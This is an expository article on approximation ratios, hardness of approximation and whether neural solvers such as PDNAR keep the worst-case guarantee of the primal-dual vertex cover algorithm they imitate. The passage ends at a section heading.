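# Can learned solvers keep the worst-case guarantees of the approximation algorithms they imitate?

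## Approximation algorithms, their guarantees and learned solvers

An approximation algorithm is a fast procedure for a hard optimization problem, with a proven guarantee on the quality of its answers. For a minimization problem, the proof shows that the value of the algorithm's answer is at most a stated factor, such as 2, times the smallest possible value on every input. According to Wayne's (2005) *Approximation Algorithms*, a set of slides for a standard textbook, the mathematician Ronald Graham published the first such analysis in 1966, for a simple rule that assigns jobs to machines.

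Since about 2016, researchers have also built solvers by training neural networks on sample inputs. Some of these networks imitate the steps of an approximation algorithm, and on inputs like those in training, they often find better solutions than the algorithm does. But the proof of the algorithm's worst-case guarantee does not automatically apply to a network that imitates the algorithm.

Whether learned solvers keep worst-case guarantees matters to anyone who must choose a solver before seeing all the inputs. A firm deciding where to open depots, for example, might pay the same fixed sum for each depot, plus a cost for each customer equal to the distance to the nearest depot. In *Learning to Approximate Uniform Facility Location via Graph Neural Networks*, Qian, Morris and colleagues (2026) trained a network for this problem and tested it on random graphs of 1,000 points in the plane.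 Its solutions cost on average 0.9 percent more than the optimum, compared with 16.6 percent more for the simple classical algorithm on which they modelled it. A firm whose inputs resemble those graphs would pick the network, but one that cannot predict its inputs, or could not survive one very bad plan, also needs to know how far above the optimum the cost could be in the worst case.

### Ratios, worst cases and averages

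An instance is one concrete input to an optimization problem, such as a particular graph. Each instance has a set of feasible solutions, and an objective function assigns each solution a value. Chekuri (2018) writes OPT(I) for the value of the best feasible solution to instance I in the lecture notes *CS 583*.

For many problems, nobody knows how to compute OPT(I) in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, but this conjecture, P ≠ NP, is unproved. Williamson and Shmoys (2011) note in *The Whats and Whys of Approximation Algorithms* that most interesting discrete optimization problems are NP-hard. Wayne observes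 that a designer facing an NP-hard problem has to sacrifice optimality, polynomial running time or the ability to handle arbitrary instances. Approximation algorithms sacrifice only optimality.

The approximation ratio on an instance I is the value of the solution found divided by OPT(I). It is at least 1 for minimization problems and at most 1 for maximization problems, though some authors invert the ratio for maximization so that it is also at least 1. For a minimization problem, a worst-case guarantee is a number α such that the ratio is proved to be at most α on every instance. α may grow with the size of the instance. The guarantee is a factor rather than a fixed difference because instances can be rescaled. If an algorithm for the travelling salesman problem always found a tour within 100 miles of the shortest, we could multiply all the distances by a huge number, run the algorithm,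 and scale back down, leaving a negligible error. Chekuri turns this into a proof that such an algorithm would solve the problem exactly, which is impossible in polynomial time unless P = NP.

People who evaluate learned solvers usually report something else: the mean ratio over instances drawn from some random source D. The two quantities are

worst case: max over all instances I of ALG(I) / OPT(I)

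average: expected value, for I drawn from D, of ALG(I) / OPT(I)

where ALG(I) is the value of the solver's solution. They can be far apart. Suppose a solver is exactly optimal on 999 instances in 1,000 and returns a solution 20 times too expensive on the last. Its mean ratio is 1.019, which looks far better than an algorithm that sits at 1.5 everywhere, and its worst ratio is 20. Randomized algorithms add a wrinkle. The classical algorithm in the facility location experiment opens depots by coin tosses, and its guarantee bounds the expected cost. But that expectation runs over the algorithm's own coins and holds for every instance separately, so it is still a worst-case guarantee over inputs.

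Roughgarden writes in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) that a good worst-case guarantee certifies an algorithm for general use, so its users don't have to work out which inputs matter in their application. The same chapter also shows how worst-case analysis can mislead. The simplex method for linear programming (optimizing a linear function under linear constraints) takes exponential time on contrived inputs, yet it routinely solves problems with millions of variables. The ellipsoid method has a polynomial worst-case bound but cannot compete with simplex in practice, so anyone who ranked the two by their worst cases would choose the wrong one. Roughgarden compares the implicit model of data to Murphy's Law, with an adversary choosing the input to defeat the algorithm, and calls this a rather paranoid way to think about most problems outside security.

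In a companion chapter, *Distributional Analysis* (2020), Roughgarden warns that designing an algorithm for good average performance on one assumed distribution can encourage "overfitting" to that assumption. He is writing about algorithms designed by hand, but the warning applies even more to a learned solver, because training fits the solver to samples from a distribution.

### Vertex cover, its relaxation and its dual

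Minimum vertex cover is a good example of how a guarantee works because the proof is short. A graph consists of vertices and edges, and each edge joins two vertices. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. Each vertex v has a weight w(v) > 0, and the task is to find a cover with the least total weight. For example, suppose the vertices are street junctions, the edges are the streets between them, and each weight is the cost of installing a camera at that junction. The task is then to choose junctions so that the cameras watch every street at the lowest total cost. The problem is NP-hard.

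One can write it as an integer program, with a variable x(v) that is 1 if v is in the cover and 0 if not:

minimize Σ w(v)·x(v), subject to x(u) + x(v) ≥ 1 for every edge uv, and x(v) ∈ {0, 1}

The linear relaxation replaces the whole-number requirement with x(v) ≥ 0 and can be solved in polynomial time. Every cover still satisfies the relaxed constraints, so the optimum of the relaxation is at most the weight of the best cover. It can be smaller, as in a triangle whose vertices all have weight 1. The best cover there uses two vertices and has weight 2, but setting every x(v) to ½ satisfies all the constraints with a total weight of 1.5.

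A simple approximation algorithm solves the relaxation and then takes every vertex with x(v) ≥ ½. The two values on each edge add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least ½ and the chosen vertices form a cover. Raising a value from ½ or more to 1 at most doubles its contribution, so the cover weighs at most twice the relaxed optimum. Converting a fractional solution into a valid discrete one is called rounding.

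The dual of this linear program is the edge packing problem, which assigns each edge e a price p(e) ≥ 0 to maximize the sum of all the prices. At every vertex v, the prices of the edges meeting there must total at most the vertex's cost, w(v). Wayne calls this constraint "fairness".

Fair prices are useful because their total is a floor under the weight of every cover. Let C be any cover. For each vertex in C, add up the prices of its edges. Each edge has at least one end in C, so its price enters the sum at least once, and the sum is therefore at least the total of all prices. By fairness the part of the sum belonging to v is at most w(v), so the whole sum is at most w(C), the total weight of C. Hence

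Σ p(e) ≤ w(C) for every cover C, including the best one

Fair prices are easy to find and give a dual bound, a provable limit on how good any solution can be. This bound gets around what looks like the main obstacle to any guarantee, because a solution close to the bound must also be close to the optimum, even if nobody knows the optimum.

### The primal–dual algorithm and the factor 2

The primal–dual algorithm constructs a cover and a set of fair prices together. Khuller, Vishkin and Young (1994), in *A Primal-Dual Parallel Approximation Technique Applied to Weighted Set and Vertex Cover*, credit Hochbaum with the first factor-2 method for weighted vertex cover, which required solving the linear program. Bar-Yehuda and Even then saw that it is enough to raise the prices one after another, each as far as it will go. Khuller, Vishkin and Young themselves raise the prices of all the edges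 at once, in rounds:

1. Set every price to 0. For each vertex, keep track of its residual weight (its weight minus the prices of its edges so far) and of its degree (the number of its edges still in the graph).
2. For each vertex, divide the residual weight by the degree. Raise the price of each remaining edge by the smaller of the two results at its ends.
3. Recompute the residual weights. A vertex whose residual weight has reached zero is "tight": add it to the cover and delete it from the graph along with its edges.
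4. Go back to step 2 if any edges remain. Otherwise return the cover.

The prices stay fair because no edge at a vertex rises by more than an equal share of the vertex's residual weight. The procedure ends because at least one vertex becomes tight in each round, since every edge at the vertex with the smallest share rises by exactly that share. To save rounds, the published version accepts a vertex as soon as its residual weight is at most a small fraction ε of its weight. The factor then becomes 2/(1 − ε), and the number of rounds is at most (1 + 2 ln(1/ε))(1 + ln m) for a graph with m edges. With ε = 0.1 and a million edges, the factor is about 2.22 and the procedure takes at most 83 rounds.

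With ε = 0 the factor is exactly 2, and the proof takes a few lines. The output C is a cover, since an edge leaves the graph only when one of its ends has entered C. Every vertex in C is tight, so the prices of its edges pay for it in full: w(v) equals their sum. Adding this up over C counts the price of each edge once for each of its ends in C, and an edge has only two ends. Writing C* for the best cover,

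w(C) = Σ over v in C of the prices at v ≤ 2·Σ p(e) ≤ 2·w(C*)

where the last step is the floor from the previous section.

This proof requires only a cover and a set of fair edge prices that, at each vertex in the cover, add up to the vertex's weight. It doesn't depend on the order in which the prices rise or on the structure of the graph. If a solver returns a cover without such prices, the cover may well be better, but this proof doesn't apply to it.

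Two examples show what the factor of 2 means. The first is a single edge joining two vertices of weight 1. Each vertex's share is 1, so the edge's price rises to 1 and both vertices become tight together. The algorithm returns both, with total weight 2, although either one alone would cover the edge, so the ratio is exactly 2. The second example, a graph of a thousand separate edges of this kind, shows that the ratio can also be 2 on large graphs. A final pass that deletes superfluous vertices would fix both examples. But if the unique games conjecture, a statement about how hard certain constraint problems are to approximate, is true, then no fast fix lowers the bound for all graphs by a fixed amount unless P = NP. The next section discusses this limit.

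A star has one centre joined to k leaves. If k is at least 2 and every vertex has weight 1, the centre's share is 1/k and each leaf's share is 1, so the value on every edge rises to 1/k. The centre is then tight, while each leaf has residual weight 1 − 1/k. The algorithm therefore picks only the centre, which is optimal because the edge values add up to 1 and no cover can weigh less than their sum.

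The outcome depends on raising the prices of all the edges together. The version Wayne presents picks one edge at a time and raises its price as far as fairness allows. On the star, the first edge's price rises to 1, which makes both the centre and one leaf tight, so the cover weighs 2. Both versions have the same guarantee, but on this instance raising the prices together gives a cover that weighs half as much. A worst-case factor leaves a lot of room for improvement on particular graphs, and training is one way to look for it.

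### Learned solvers

A learned solver is a solver whose behaviour comes from fitting it to sample instances. It may be a neural network or a program that an automated search has found. For problems on graphs the usual choice is a graph neural network. Such a network stores a list of numbers at each vertex, initially describing things like the vertex's weight and degree. In each round, every vertex receives a message computed from the numbers at each of its neighbours, the network combines the messages by an operation that ignores their order (a sum, a minimum or a maximum), and a small learned function computes the vertex's new numbers from the old ones and the combined message. In symbols,

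h(v) ← φ( h(v), ⊕ ψ(h(u)) over all neighbours u of v )

where h(v) is the list at v, ψ and φ are the learned functions and ⊕ is the combining operation. Since the same two functions serve at every vertex, a network trained on small graphs also runs on large ones. After the last round a further learned function turns each h(v) into an output, for instance a probability that v belongs in the cover.

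The primal–dual algorithm already has nearly this form, since each edge takes a minimum over its two endpoints and each vertex takes a sum over its edges. *Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (He and Vitercik, 2025) presents a network built around that correspondence. A later section examines the network.

Developers differ mainly in what they train on. The direct way is to train the network to match optimal solutions. But computing these for an NP-hard problem becomes infeasible as instances grow, an objection that *Can Computational Reducibility Lead to Transferable Models for Graph Combinatorial Optimization?* (2026) raises against the whole approach. The intermediate steps of a classical algorithm (here the prices, the residual weights and the vertices chosen in each round) can also serve as targets. They take less computation to produce and are available for graphs of any size.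 He and Vitercik use both kinds of target, taking optimal solutions only from graphs of 16 vertices.

Solvers can also be trained without labels. In reinforcement learning, the solver builds a solution step by step and the developers reward it according to the objective. *Projecting Latent RL Actions* (2026) describes this as feedback on individual steps instead of a finished answer to copy. Qian and colleagues use a more direct method. Their network gives each point a probability of opening a depot there, and any point left with no open depot nearby then opens its own. They write the expected total cost of this procedure as an explicit, differentiable function of the probabilities, so gradient descent can lower it without any solved instances.

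None of these training methods bounds the ratio by itself. Most designs do ensure that the output is valid. If a network's output leaves some edges uncovered, a simple routine can add vertices until every edge is covered. But a valid cover can be much larger than the smallest one. On the star, the set of all k leaves is a valid cover with a ratio of k, and a network that selected leaves over centres would return it.

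### Three meanings of keeping the guarantee

A claim that a learned solver keeps the guarantee of the algorithm it imitates could mean one of three things, each needing different evidence: that the same bound holds on every instance, that it holds on average, or that each solution comes with a bound someone has checked.

The original proof establishes the same bound on every instance. For a learned vertex cover solver to keep this guarantee, the trained network, with its final weights, must never return a cover more than twice as heavy as the best. Testing cannot show this, because there are infinitely many graphs. It requires either a proof about the trained network or a design in which the bound holds for any weights. He and Vitercik prove that some setting of their network's weights reproduces the algorithm and so has the same approximation factor, but this does not guarantee that training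 finds such a setting.

A bound on the average ratio is easier to obtain than a worst-case bound, but it guarantees less. If every ratio is at most 2, then so is the mean over any distribution, but a low mean doesn't rule out a high worst ratio. The solver with a mean of 1.019, for example, had a worst ratio of 20. The mean also depends on the distribution of inputs. When Qian and colleagues ran the network with the mean ratio of 1.009 on denser graphs, with 17 neighbours per point on average, the mean rose to 1.124. Retraining on graphs of mixed density brought it down to about 1.01 on those same dense graphs, but this fix required knowing in advance that dense graphs would occur.

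A bound checked on each solution holds wherever the solution came from. For any cover C and any set of fair prices, w(C) is at most w(C) / Σ p(e) times the optimum, and anyone can verify this by checking the prices at each vertex and doing one division. The check doesn't guarantee a good factor in advance, and a bad cover will get a large one, but the user finds out before acting on it. The factor can also make a good cover look worse than it is. On the triangle with unit weights, fair prices cannot total more than 1.5, so even the optimal cover, with weight 2, can only be certified as within a factor of 4/3.

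## What complexity theory rules out for any fast solver

If P ≠ NP and the Unique Games Conjecture holds, no polynomial-time solver can guarantee a factor of 1.99 for vertex cover, or any other constant factor below 2. The primal–dual algorithm's factor of 2 would then be the best possible constant, and neither training nor better hand design could lower it. The limit applies to every kind of solver because its proof depends only on a solver's running time and the quality of its answers.

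### How a better ratio would solve 3-SAT

The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would mean that P = NP.

A reduction from 3-SAT to vertex cover is a fast procedure that turns any formula into a graph H and a number κ, such that H has a cover of at most κ vertices exactly when the formula is satisfiable. This makes exact vertex cover NP-hard but does not rule out approximation. An unsatisfiable formula might give a graph whose smallest cover has κ + 1 vertices, and a solver that guarantees only a factor of 1.9 may return covers too large to distinguish κ from κ + 1.

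Proving that a problem is hard to approximate requires a reduction with a gap. *Pair-Merge Tokenisation Is Hard to Approximate on Binary Strings* (2026) uses a reduction that maps satisfiable formulas to graphs with a vertex cover of at most κ vertices, and unsatisfiable formulas to graphs in which every vertex cover has at least (1 + ε₀)κ vertices, for some fixed ε₀ > 0.

Suppose a reduction with a gap of 1.95 turns some formula into a graph with κ = 1,000, and a solver never returns a cover larger than 1.9 times the optimum. If the formula is satisfiable, the smallest cover has at most 1,000 vertices, so the solver returns at most 1,900. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every cover has at least 1,950 vertices, so the solver returns at least that many. Checking the size of the returned cover is therefore enough to decide whether the formula is satisfiable. Since the reduction and the solver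 both run in polynomial time, P would equal NP.

The gaps come from the PCP theorem, a 1990s result about proofs that a verifier can check by reading a few randomly chosen bits. Johan Håstad derived a strong form of it for systems of equations, each of which fixes whether the sum of three 0/1 variables is even or odd. He showed that it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which some assignment satisfies nearly all the equations from systems in which no assignment satisfies much more than half. Random guessing satisfies half of them on average, so no fast algorithm can guarantee noticeably more than guessing does. *Improved Approximation and Hardness Bounds for β-TSP* (Liu, Spalding-Jamieson and Zheng, 2026) starts from Håstad's result. To reach a graph problem, researchers replace each equation with a small piece of graph, called a "gadget", that adds more to the value being minimized when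 the equation is violated. Gadgets also add to this value when every equation is satisfied, which shrinks the gap.

### The Unique Games theorem

For many problems, the resulting gaps were smaller than the factors that algorithms achieve. According to *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026), the best NP-hardness result for vertex cover before October 2026 was a factor of √2, about 1.414, so a fast solver with a factor of 1.5 was still conceivable. Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them, was in a similar position. The Goemans–Williamson algorithm, which rounds a vector relaxation, has a ratio of about 0.878, but hardness was known only for ratios above 16/17, about 0.941.

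In 2002, Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, which would close both gaps if true. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) presents the underlying problem as a colouring task. Each edge of a graph carries a rule that matches every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other, and the goal is to colour the vertices to obey as many rules as possible. If some colouring obeys all of them, it is easy to find one by picking a colour for one vertex, following the rules outwards, and starting again with another colour if they clash. The conjecture concerns graphs where a few rules must fail. It states that for every ε > 0, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs in which some colouring obeys at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules from graphs in which no colouring obeys more than a fraction ε.

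While the conjecture was open, researchers proved many results that depended on it. If it was true, no fast algorithm could beat a ratio of 0.878 for Max-Cut or 2 for vertex cover, and semidefinite relaxations (the kind Goemans and Williamson used) gave the best possible ratio for a large class of problems. But many experts doubted the conjecture, as Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Mathocalypse*.

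On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that one of its models had found. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the theoretical computer science in that release, states that for every fixed ε and δ between 0 and ½, a deterministic polynomial-time reduction turns 3-SAT formulas into unique games over a fixed set of colours. Satisfiable formulas give games in which some colouring obeys a fraction of at least 1 − ε of the rules, and unsatisfiable formulas give games in which no colouring obeys more than δ. The full statement also has a formal proof in the proof-checking language Lean. According to the background in Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), the result settled one of the most famous open questions in the field.

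The same release contains direct proofs that it is NP-hard to approximate Max-Cut within any fixed factor above the Goemans–Williamson constant, and vertex cover within any fixed factor below 2, even on simple, unweighted graphs. These proofs start from older PCP results and do not use the Unique Games theorem, so each threshold now has two separate derivations.

### What follows for a learned solver

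A trained network that runs in polynomial time is a polynomial-time algorithm, so the thresholds apply to it. Unless P = NP, for every fixed factor below 2 there are graphs on which the network's cover exceeds that factor. Under the same assumption, for every fixed ratio above the Goemans–Williamson constant there are graphs on which its cut falls short of that ratio. The same limits apply to running the network alongside a classical algorithm and keeping the better answer, because the combination also runs in polynomial time.

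Some classical algorithms do slightly better than 2 on graphs of any given size. The theorem allows this because it rules out only a fixed improvement on 2, and the advantage of these algorithms shrinks toward zero as the graphs grow.

The thresholds limit how good a worst-case ratio can be, but they don't guarantee that any particular solver reaches that limit. A learned vertex cover solver might have a worst-case ratio of 2, or it might return all k leaves of a star and have no constant ratio.

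The thresholds also don't limit the average ratio on a given training distribution. On bipartite graphs, whose vertices split into two groups with every edge running between them, a classical algorithm finds a minimum cover in polynomial time. A solver trained on such graphs could be optimal on all of them without contradicting the hardness theorem. The proof of that theorem uses graphs that encode logical formulas, and a user's data may contain nothing like them, so a mean ratio of 1.01 on a test set is compatible with the theorem.

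### One set of weights, or one for each size

P ≠ NP is the right assumption when a solver uses the same weights for inputs of every size, because the weights are then constants in an ordinary program. There may be a trillion of them, and computing them may have taken months, but neither changes how the running time grows with the input.

Ruling out a better ratio requires a different assumption if developers train a separate network for every graph size. Training could then spend any amount of computation on each size and store the results in the weights, and a single polynomial-time program might not be able to reproduce them. If each network has polynomially many weights of limited precision, the networks amount to a family of circuits, one per input size. A better ratio would then yield polynomial-size circuits for 3-SAT, which is impossible if NP lacks polynomial-size circuits. This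 assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, but most researchers also believe it. Karp and Lipton showed in 1980 that if it failed, the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of complexity classes built on top of NP, would collapse to its second level.

Both versions concern inputs that grow without limit. If a solver only runs on graphs with up to 1,000 vertices, neither assumption gives a numerical lower bound on its worst ratio, because a large enough program could in principle solve every such graph exactly.

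### Coin tosses and longer searches

Many learned solvers sample their answers at random. In the earlier example, with a gap of 1.95, a solver whose expected ratio is at most 1.9 on every graph returns a cover of expected size at most 1,900 when the formula is satisfiable. By Markov's inequality, the chance that one run returns 1,950 or more is at most 1,900/1,950, so each run has at least a 2.5 percent chance of falling below 1,950. With 200 independent runs, the chance that at least one does is over 99 percent. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no run can return less than 1,950. Such a solver would therefore give a fast randomized algorithm for 3-SAT, and ruling it out requires assuming that no such algorithm exists. The circuit assumption is also enough, because Leonard Adleman proved that, for each input size, some fixed choice of coin tosses works for all inputs.

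Other solvers use a network to guide a search such as branch and bound, whose running time can grow exponentially. P ≠ NP places no limit on the ratio of such a solver, since exhaustive search always finds the optimum. To estimate how much time a better ratio would take, researchers usually assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c > 0.

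The exponential time hypothesis is false. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm whose running time is a polynomial times 2^O(n·log log n/√log n), as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, also with a Lean proof. Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis no longer have that support, though some may still be true. The NP-hardness thresholds for Max-Cut and vertex cover do not depend on it.

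For now the new algorithm makes no practical difference to search. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The method also gives no faster exact algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The best exact algorithms for it still take roughly 2^n steps.

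A weaker assumption restores much of what was lost. *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds under Almost ETH for Approximating Euclidean k-means* (Karthik and Minzer, 2026) uses the Almost Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−γ)) for any constant γ between 0 and 1. The October algorithms don't contradict this hypothesis, since n·log log n/√log n eventually exceeds n^(1−γ). Under it, there is a small δ > 0 such that no algorithm approximates vertex cover within 1 + δ in time 2^(n^(1−β)), for any constant β between 0 and 1, even on sparse graphs.

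For factors close to 2, the same reasoning gives a weaker bound. If a reduction turns a formula with s variables into a graph with s^c vertices, a solver that beats the factor on N vertices needs at least about 2^(N^((1−γ)/c)) time. This is more than polynomial, but only barely if c is huge. The exponent in the Unique Games reduction is enormous. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes it as "tower-like", meaning it grows like a stack of repeated powers. The size of the reduction explains why the hardness result is compatible with a much older algorithm that solves unique games in subexponential time.

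### Limits on shallow graph networks

Graph neural networks with few rounds of message passing have stricter limits, which hold even if P = NP. These limits come from the theory of distributed computing, which studies networks of computers that exchange messages only with their neighbours.

In 2019, Sato, Yamada and Kashima made this connection in *Approximation Ratios of Graph Neural Networks for Combinatorial Problems*. Suppose a graph neural network runs on a ring of ten vertices, all with weight 1 and identical starting numbers. Every vertex receives the same messages in every round, so all ten end with the same output. The only cover the network can return contains all ten vertices, but five would be enough (every second vertex), so its ratio is 2. The primal–dual algorithm that raises all prices together also returns all ten, because every price rises to ½ and all the vertices become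 tight at once. For the minimum dominating set problem, where every vertex must be in the chosen set or next to a member of it, the same symmetry forces a ratio of 3 on a ring of nine. Giving each vertex a random number or a unique label breaks the symmetry.

Giving vertices unique labels doesn't remove the limits on communication. *What Graph Neural Networks Cannot Learn* (Loukas, 2020) shows this for networks whose vertices can compute any function of what they receive. If only a few edges connect two halves of a graph, the information that crosses between them is at most proportional to the number of rounds times the size of each message. Some problems require a lot of information to cross. With messages of fixed size, a network that finds a minimum vertex cover on every graph with n vertices needs a number of rounds that grows almost as fast as n².

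Approximation needs fewer rounds, but the number still grows with the size of the graph. Kuhn, Moscibroda and Wattenhofer proved in 2004 that no distributed procedure with a fixed number of rounds achieves a constant factor for vertex cover on all graphs. A graph neural network with ten layers and no global step therefore cannot guarantee a factor of 2 on all graphs, whatever its weights. The primal–dual algorithm avoids this limit because its number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of edges.

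These results concern the worst case, but Gamarnik's *Barriers for the Performance of Graph Neural Networks in Discrete Random Structures* (2023) gives a limit that applies to typical inputs. The task is to find a large independent set, a set of vertices with no edges between them, in a sparse random graph. Above a certain size, any two independent sets share either many vertices or few, never an intermediate number. When the random input is changed piece by piece, the output of a fixed-depth network changes only gradually. It therefore cannot jump from one kind of overlap to the other, so the network cannot reliably find sets above that size. When the average degree is large, the barrier is at about half the size of the largest independent set, and a simple greedy algorithm already finds sets of that size. More training data cannot get a fixed-depth network past this barrier, but greater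 depth might.

### The gap for the travelling salesman

The best algorithms for Max-Cut and vertex cover now match the hardness results, but a wide gap remains for the travelling salesman problem. The goal there is to find the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. In the metric version, distances obey the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct route.

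| Problem | Best proved ratio in polynomial time | NP-hard to guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Max-Cut | about 0.878 | any fixed ratio above that constant |
| Vertex cover | 2 | any fixed ratio below 2 |
| Metric travelling salesman | 1.5 − 10⁻³⁴ | any fixed ratio below 111/110 (about 1.009) |
| Travelling salesman, all distances 1 or 2 | 8/7 (about 1.143) | any fixed ratio below 2639/2634 (about 1.002) |
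| Travelling salesman, arbitrary distances | none | any constant ratio |

Christofides obtained the factor 3/2 for metric TSP in 1976, and researchers have since improved it only very slightly. Progress on hardness has also been slow. *New Inapproximability Bounds for TSP* (2013) proved a hardness bound of 123/122, and later work raised it to 117/116. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025) reached 111/110 with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to search for programs. AlphaEvolve found a better gadget for one step of the reduction, and the rest of the argument stayed the same.

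The bounds are so close to 1 because the gadgets shrink the gap relative to the tour's length. In the version with distances 1 and 2, a tour of N cities has length N + q, where q is the number of steps of length 2. Liu and colleagues arrange the distances so that q increases with the number of equations an assignment violates. In the original system, that number is either close to zero or close to half of all the equations. But the gadgets need so many cities per equation that the difference is only 5/2634 of the whole tour's length, or about 0.2 percent.

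Many researchers expect that an approximation factor of 4/3 is achievable. The four-thirds conjecture states that the optimal tour is never more than 4/3 times as long as the optimum of the standard linear relaxation. Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel (2026), in *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings*, report that the conjecture remains open even for graphic instances, where the distance between two cities is the number of edges on the shortest path between them in a graph. They lowered the best factor for these instances from 7/5 to 89/64, about 1.391, the first improvement in 14 years. Jin, Klein and Williamson (2026), in *Maximum Entropy is a 10/7-Approximation Algorithm for the TSP*, point to instances on which the algorithm that first beat 3/2 does no better than 11/8, so a proof of 4/3 would need a different algorithm.

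Without the triangle inequality, no polynomial-time solver can guarantee a constant approximation ratio for TSP unless P = NP. *TSP with Predictions* (2026) shows that this holds even when the solver receives predictions with arbitrarily small error. In the metric case, a learned solver with a proved worst-case ratio of 1.2 would improve on the guarantee of every known polynomial-time algorithm without contradicting any known hardness result.

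## Learning to imitate a primal–dual algorithm

If P ≠ NP, the best constant factor a learned vertex cover solver could keep is 2, which the primal–dual algorithm guarantees. He and Vitercik trained a network called PDNAR (primal–dual neural algorithmic reasoning) to follow this algorithm round by round. In tests, the trained network usually found lighter covers than the algorithm did. They proved that the network can achieve the algorithm's factor, but the proof uses different network weights from those found in training, so it doesn't bound the trained network's worst-case ratio.

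### Neural algorithmic reasoning

Neural algorithmic reasoning means training a network to reproduce the intermediate steps of a classical algorithm as well as its final answer. Developers run the algorithm on sample inputs, record its state after every step, and use these states, called hints, as training targets. In the usual design, an encoder turns the current state into lists of numbers, a processor (normally a graph neural network) updates those lists to carry out one step, and a decoder converts the result into the next state. The processor uses the same weights at every step.

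Researchers hope that a network that has learned the steps will also work on inputs much larger than those in training. Most of this research imitates algorithms that solve easier problems exactly. The examples in *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) include breadth-first search, the Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths and Prim's algorithm for spanning trees. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* (Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues, 2023) reports that the accuracy of existing networks fell significantly on larger inputs, and proposes a training method that improved it by up to a factor of three. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (Schutz, Darvariu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual measure of accuracy, the share of vertices with the correct label, hides failures, because one wrong label in a shortest-path problem can ruin every path. On graphs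 larger than those in training, networks struggle to get every label right on more than half of the graphs.

For NP-hard problems, developers can record the steps of an approximation algorithm instead. *Dual Algorithmic Reasoning* (2023) was a step toward this, with a network that learned maximum flow and minimum cut together. These two problems are duals with equal optimal values, and the paper suggested extending the approach to pairs where the dual gives only a bound. Vertex cover and edge prices form such a pair.

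### How the network mirrors the algorithm

He and Vitercik built PDNAR for the hitting set problem, which includes vertex cover as a special case. Given weighted elements and a collection of sets of these elements, the task is to choose elements with the least total weight so that every set contains at least one of them. In vertex cover, the elements are the vertices and each edge is a set of two. The primal–dual algorithm also works for hitting set, with a dual variable for each set. Its approximation factor becomes the size of the largest set, because a set's dual variable can count once for each of its elements.

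The network runs on a two-sided graph. Each element has a node on the left, which represents a primal variable (whether to choose the element). Each set has a node on the right, which represents a dual variable (the set's price). Links join each element to the sets that contain it. For vertex cover, one round goes as follows:

1. Two small networks encode the residual weight and the degree of each vertex v as lists h(v) and k(v).
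2. Each edge e computes h(e) ← min g(h(v), k(v)) over its two ends v. This corresponds to raising the edge's price by the smaller of the two shares.
3. Each vertex computes h(v) ← u(h(v), Σ h(e)), summing over its edges. This corresponds to subtracting the price increases from the residual weight.
4. Separate decoders read off the probability that each vertex joins the cover, its new residual weight, and the price increase on each edge. Vertices with a probability above 0.5 join the cover and leave the graph along with their edges.

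The functions g and u are learned. The rounds continue until the cover is complete or the number of rounds reaches the number of vertices. Since the number of rounds can grow with the graph, the limits on networks of fixed depth do not apply to PDNAR.

For hitting set, He and Vitercik imitate a variant of the algorithm that raises all prices by the same amount in each round. This amount depends on every set, so they add a node that is linked to all the sets, takes the minimum and passes it back. This version of the network chooses one element per round.

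The training loss has two parts:

L = (1/K)·Σ L_algo(t) + L_opt

Here K is the number of rounds, and L_algo(t) measures how far the decoded quantities in round t are from the algorithm's recorded ones. L_opt measures how far the network's final selection is from an optimal solution, which an exact solver computes for each small training instance.

### The representation theorem

A representation theorem states that some setting of a network's weights reproduces a given algorithm. He and Vitercik prove one for PDNAR. With eight layers, there are weights for which the network's decoded quantities equal the algorithm's in every round, on every instance. A network with these weights therefore has the algorithm's approximation factor. For hitting set, this factor is the size of the largest set, and for the faster version of the vertex cover algorithm, it is 2/(1 − ε).

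The proof writes the weights down explicitly. The main difficulty is division, because the algorithm needs each vertex's share r/d (its residual weight divided by its degree), and network layers mostly add and multiply by constants. The construction therefore feeds the network ln r and ln d, and one layer subtracts them. The ELU activation function, which equals eˣ − 1 for x ≤ 0, then turns the difference back into a ratio:

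ELU(ln r − ln d) + 1 = r/d

This works when r ≤ d, which holds whenever all weights are at most 1. Dividing all of an instance's weights by the largest one ensures this. Taking the minimum over an edge's ends then gives exactly the algorithm's price increase, and a subtraction gives the new residual weight.

The network's encoder receives ln(d + 1) in the experiments, instead of the ln d used in the proof. With the weights from the proof, the network would therefore compute r/(d + 1). Prices would then rise a little too slowly for any vertex to become exactly tight, but the version that accepts a vertex once its residual weight is small enough would still finish.

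### Why the theorem does not cover the trained network

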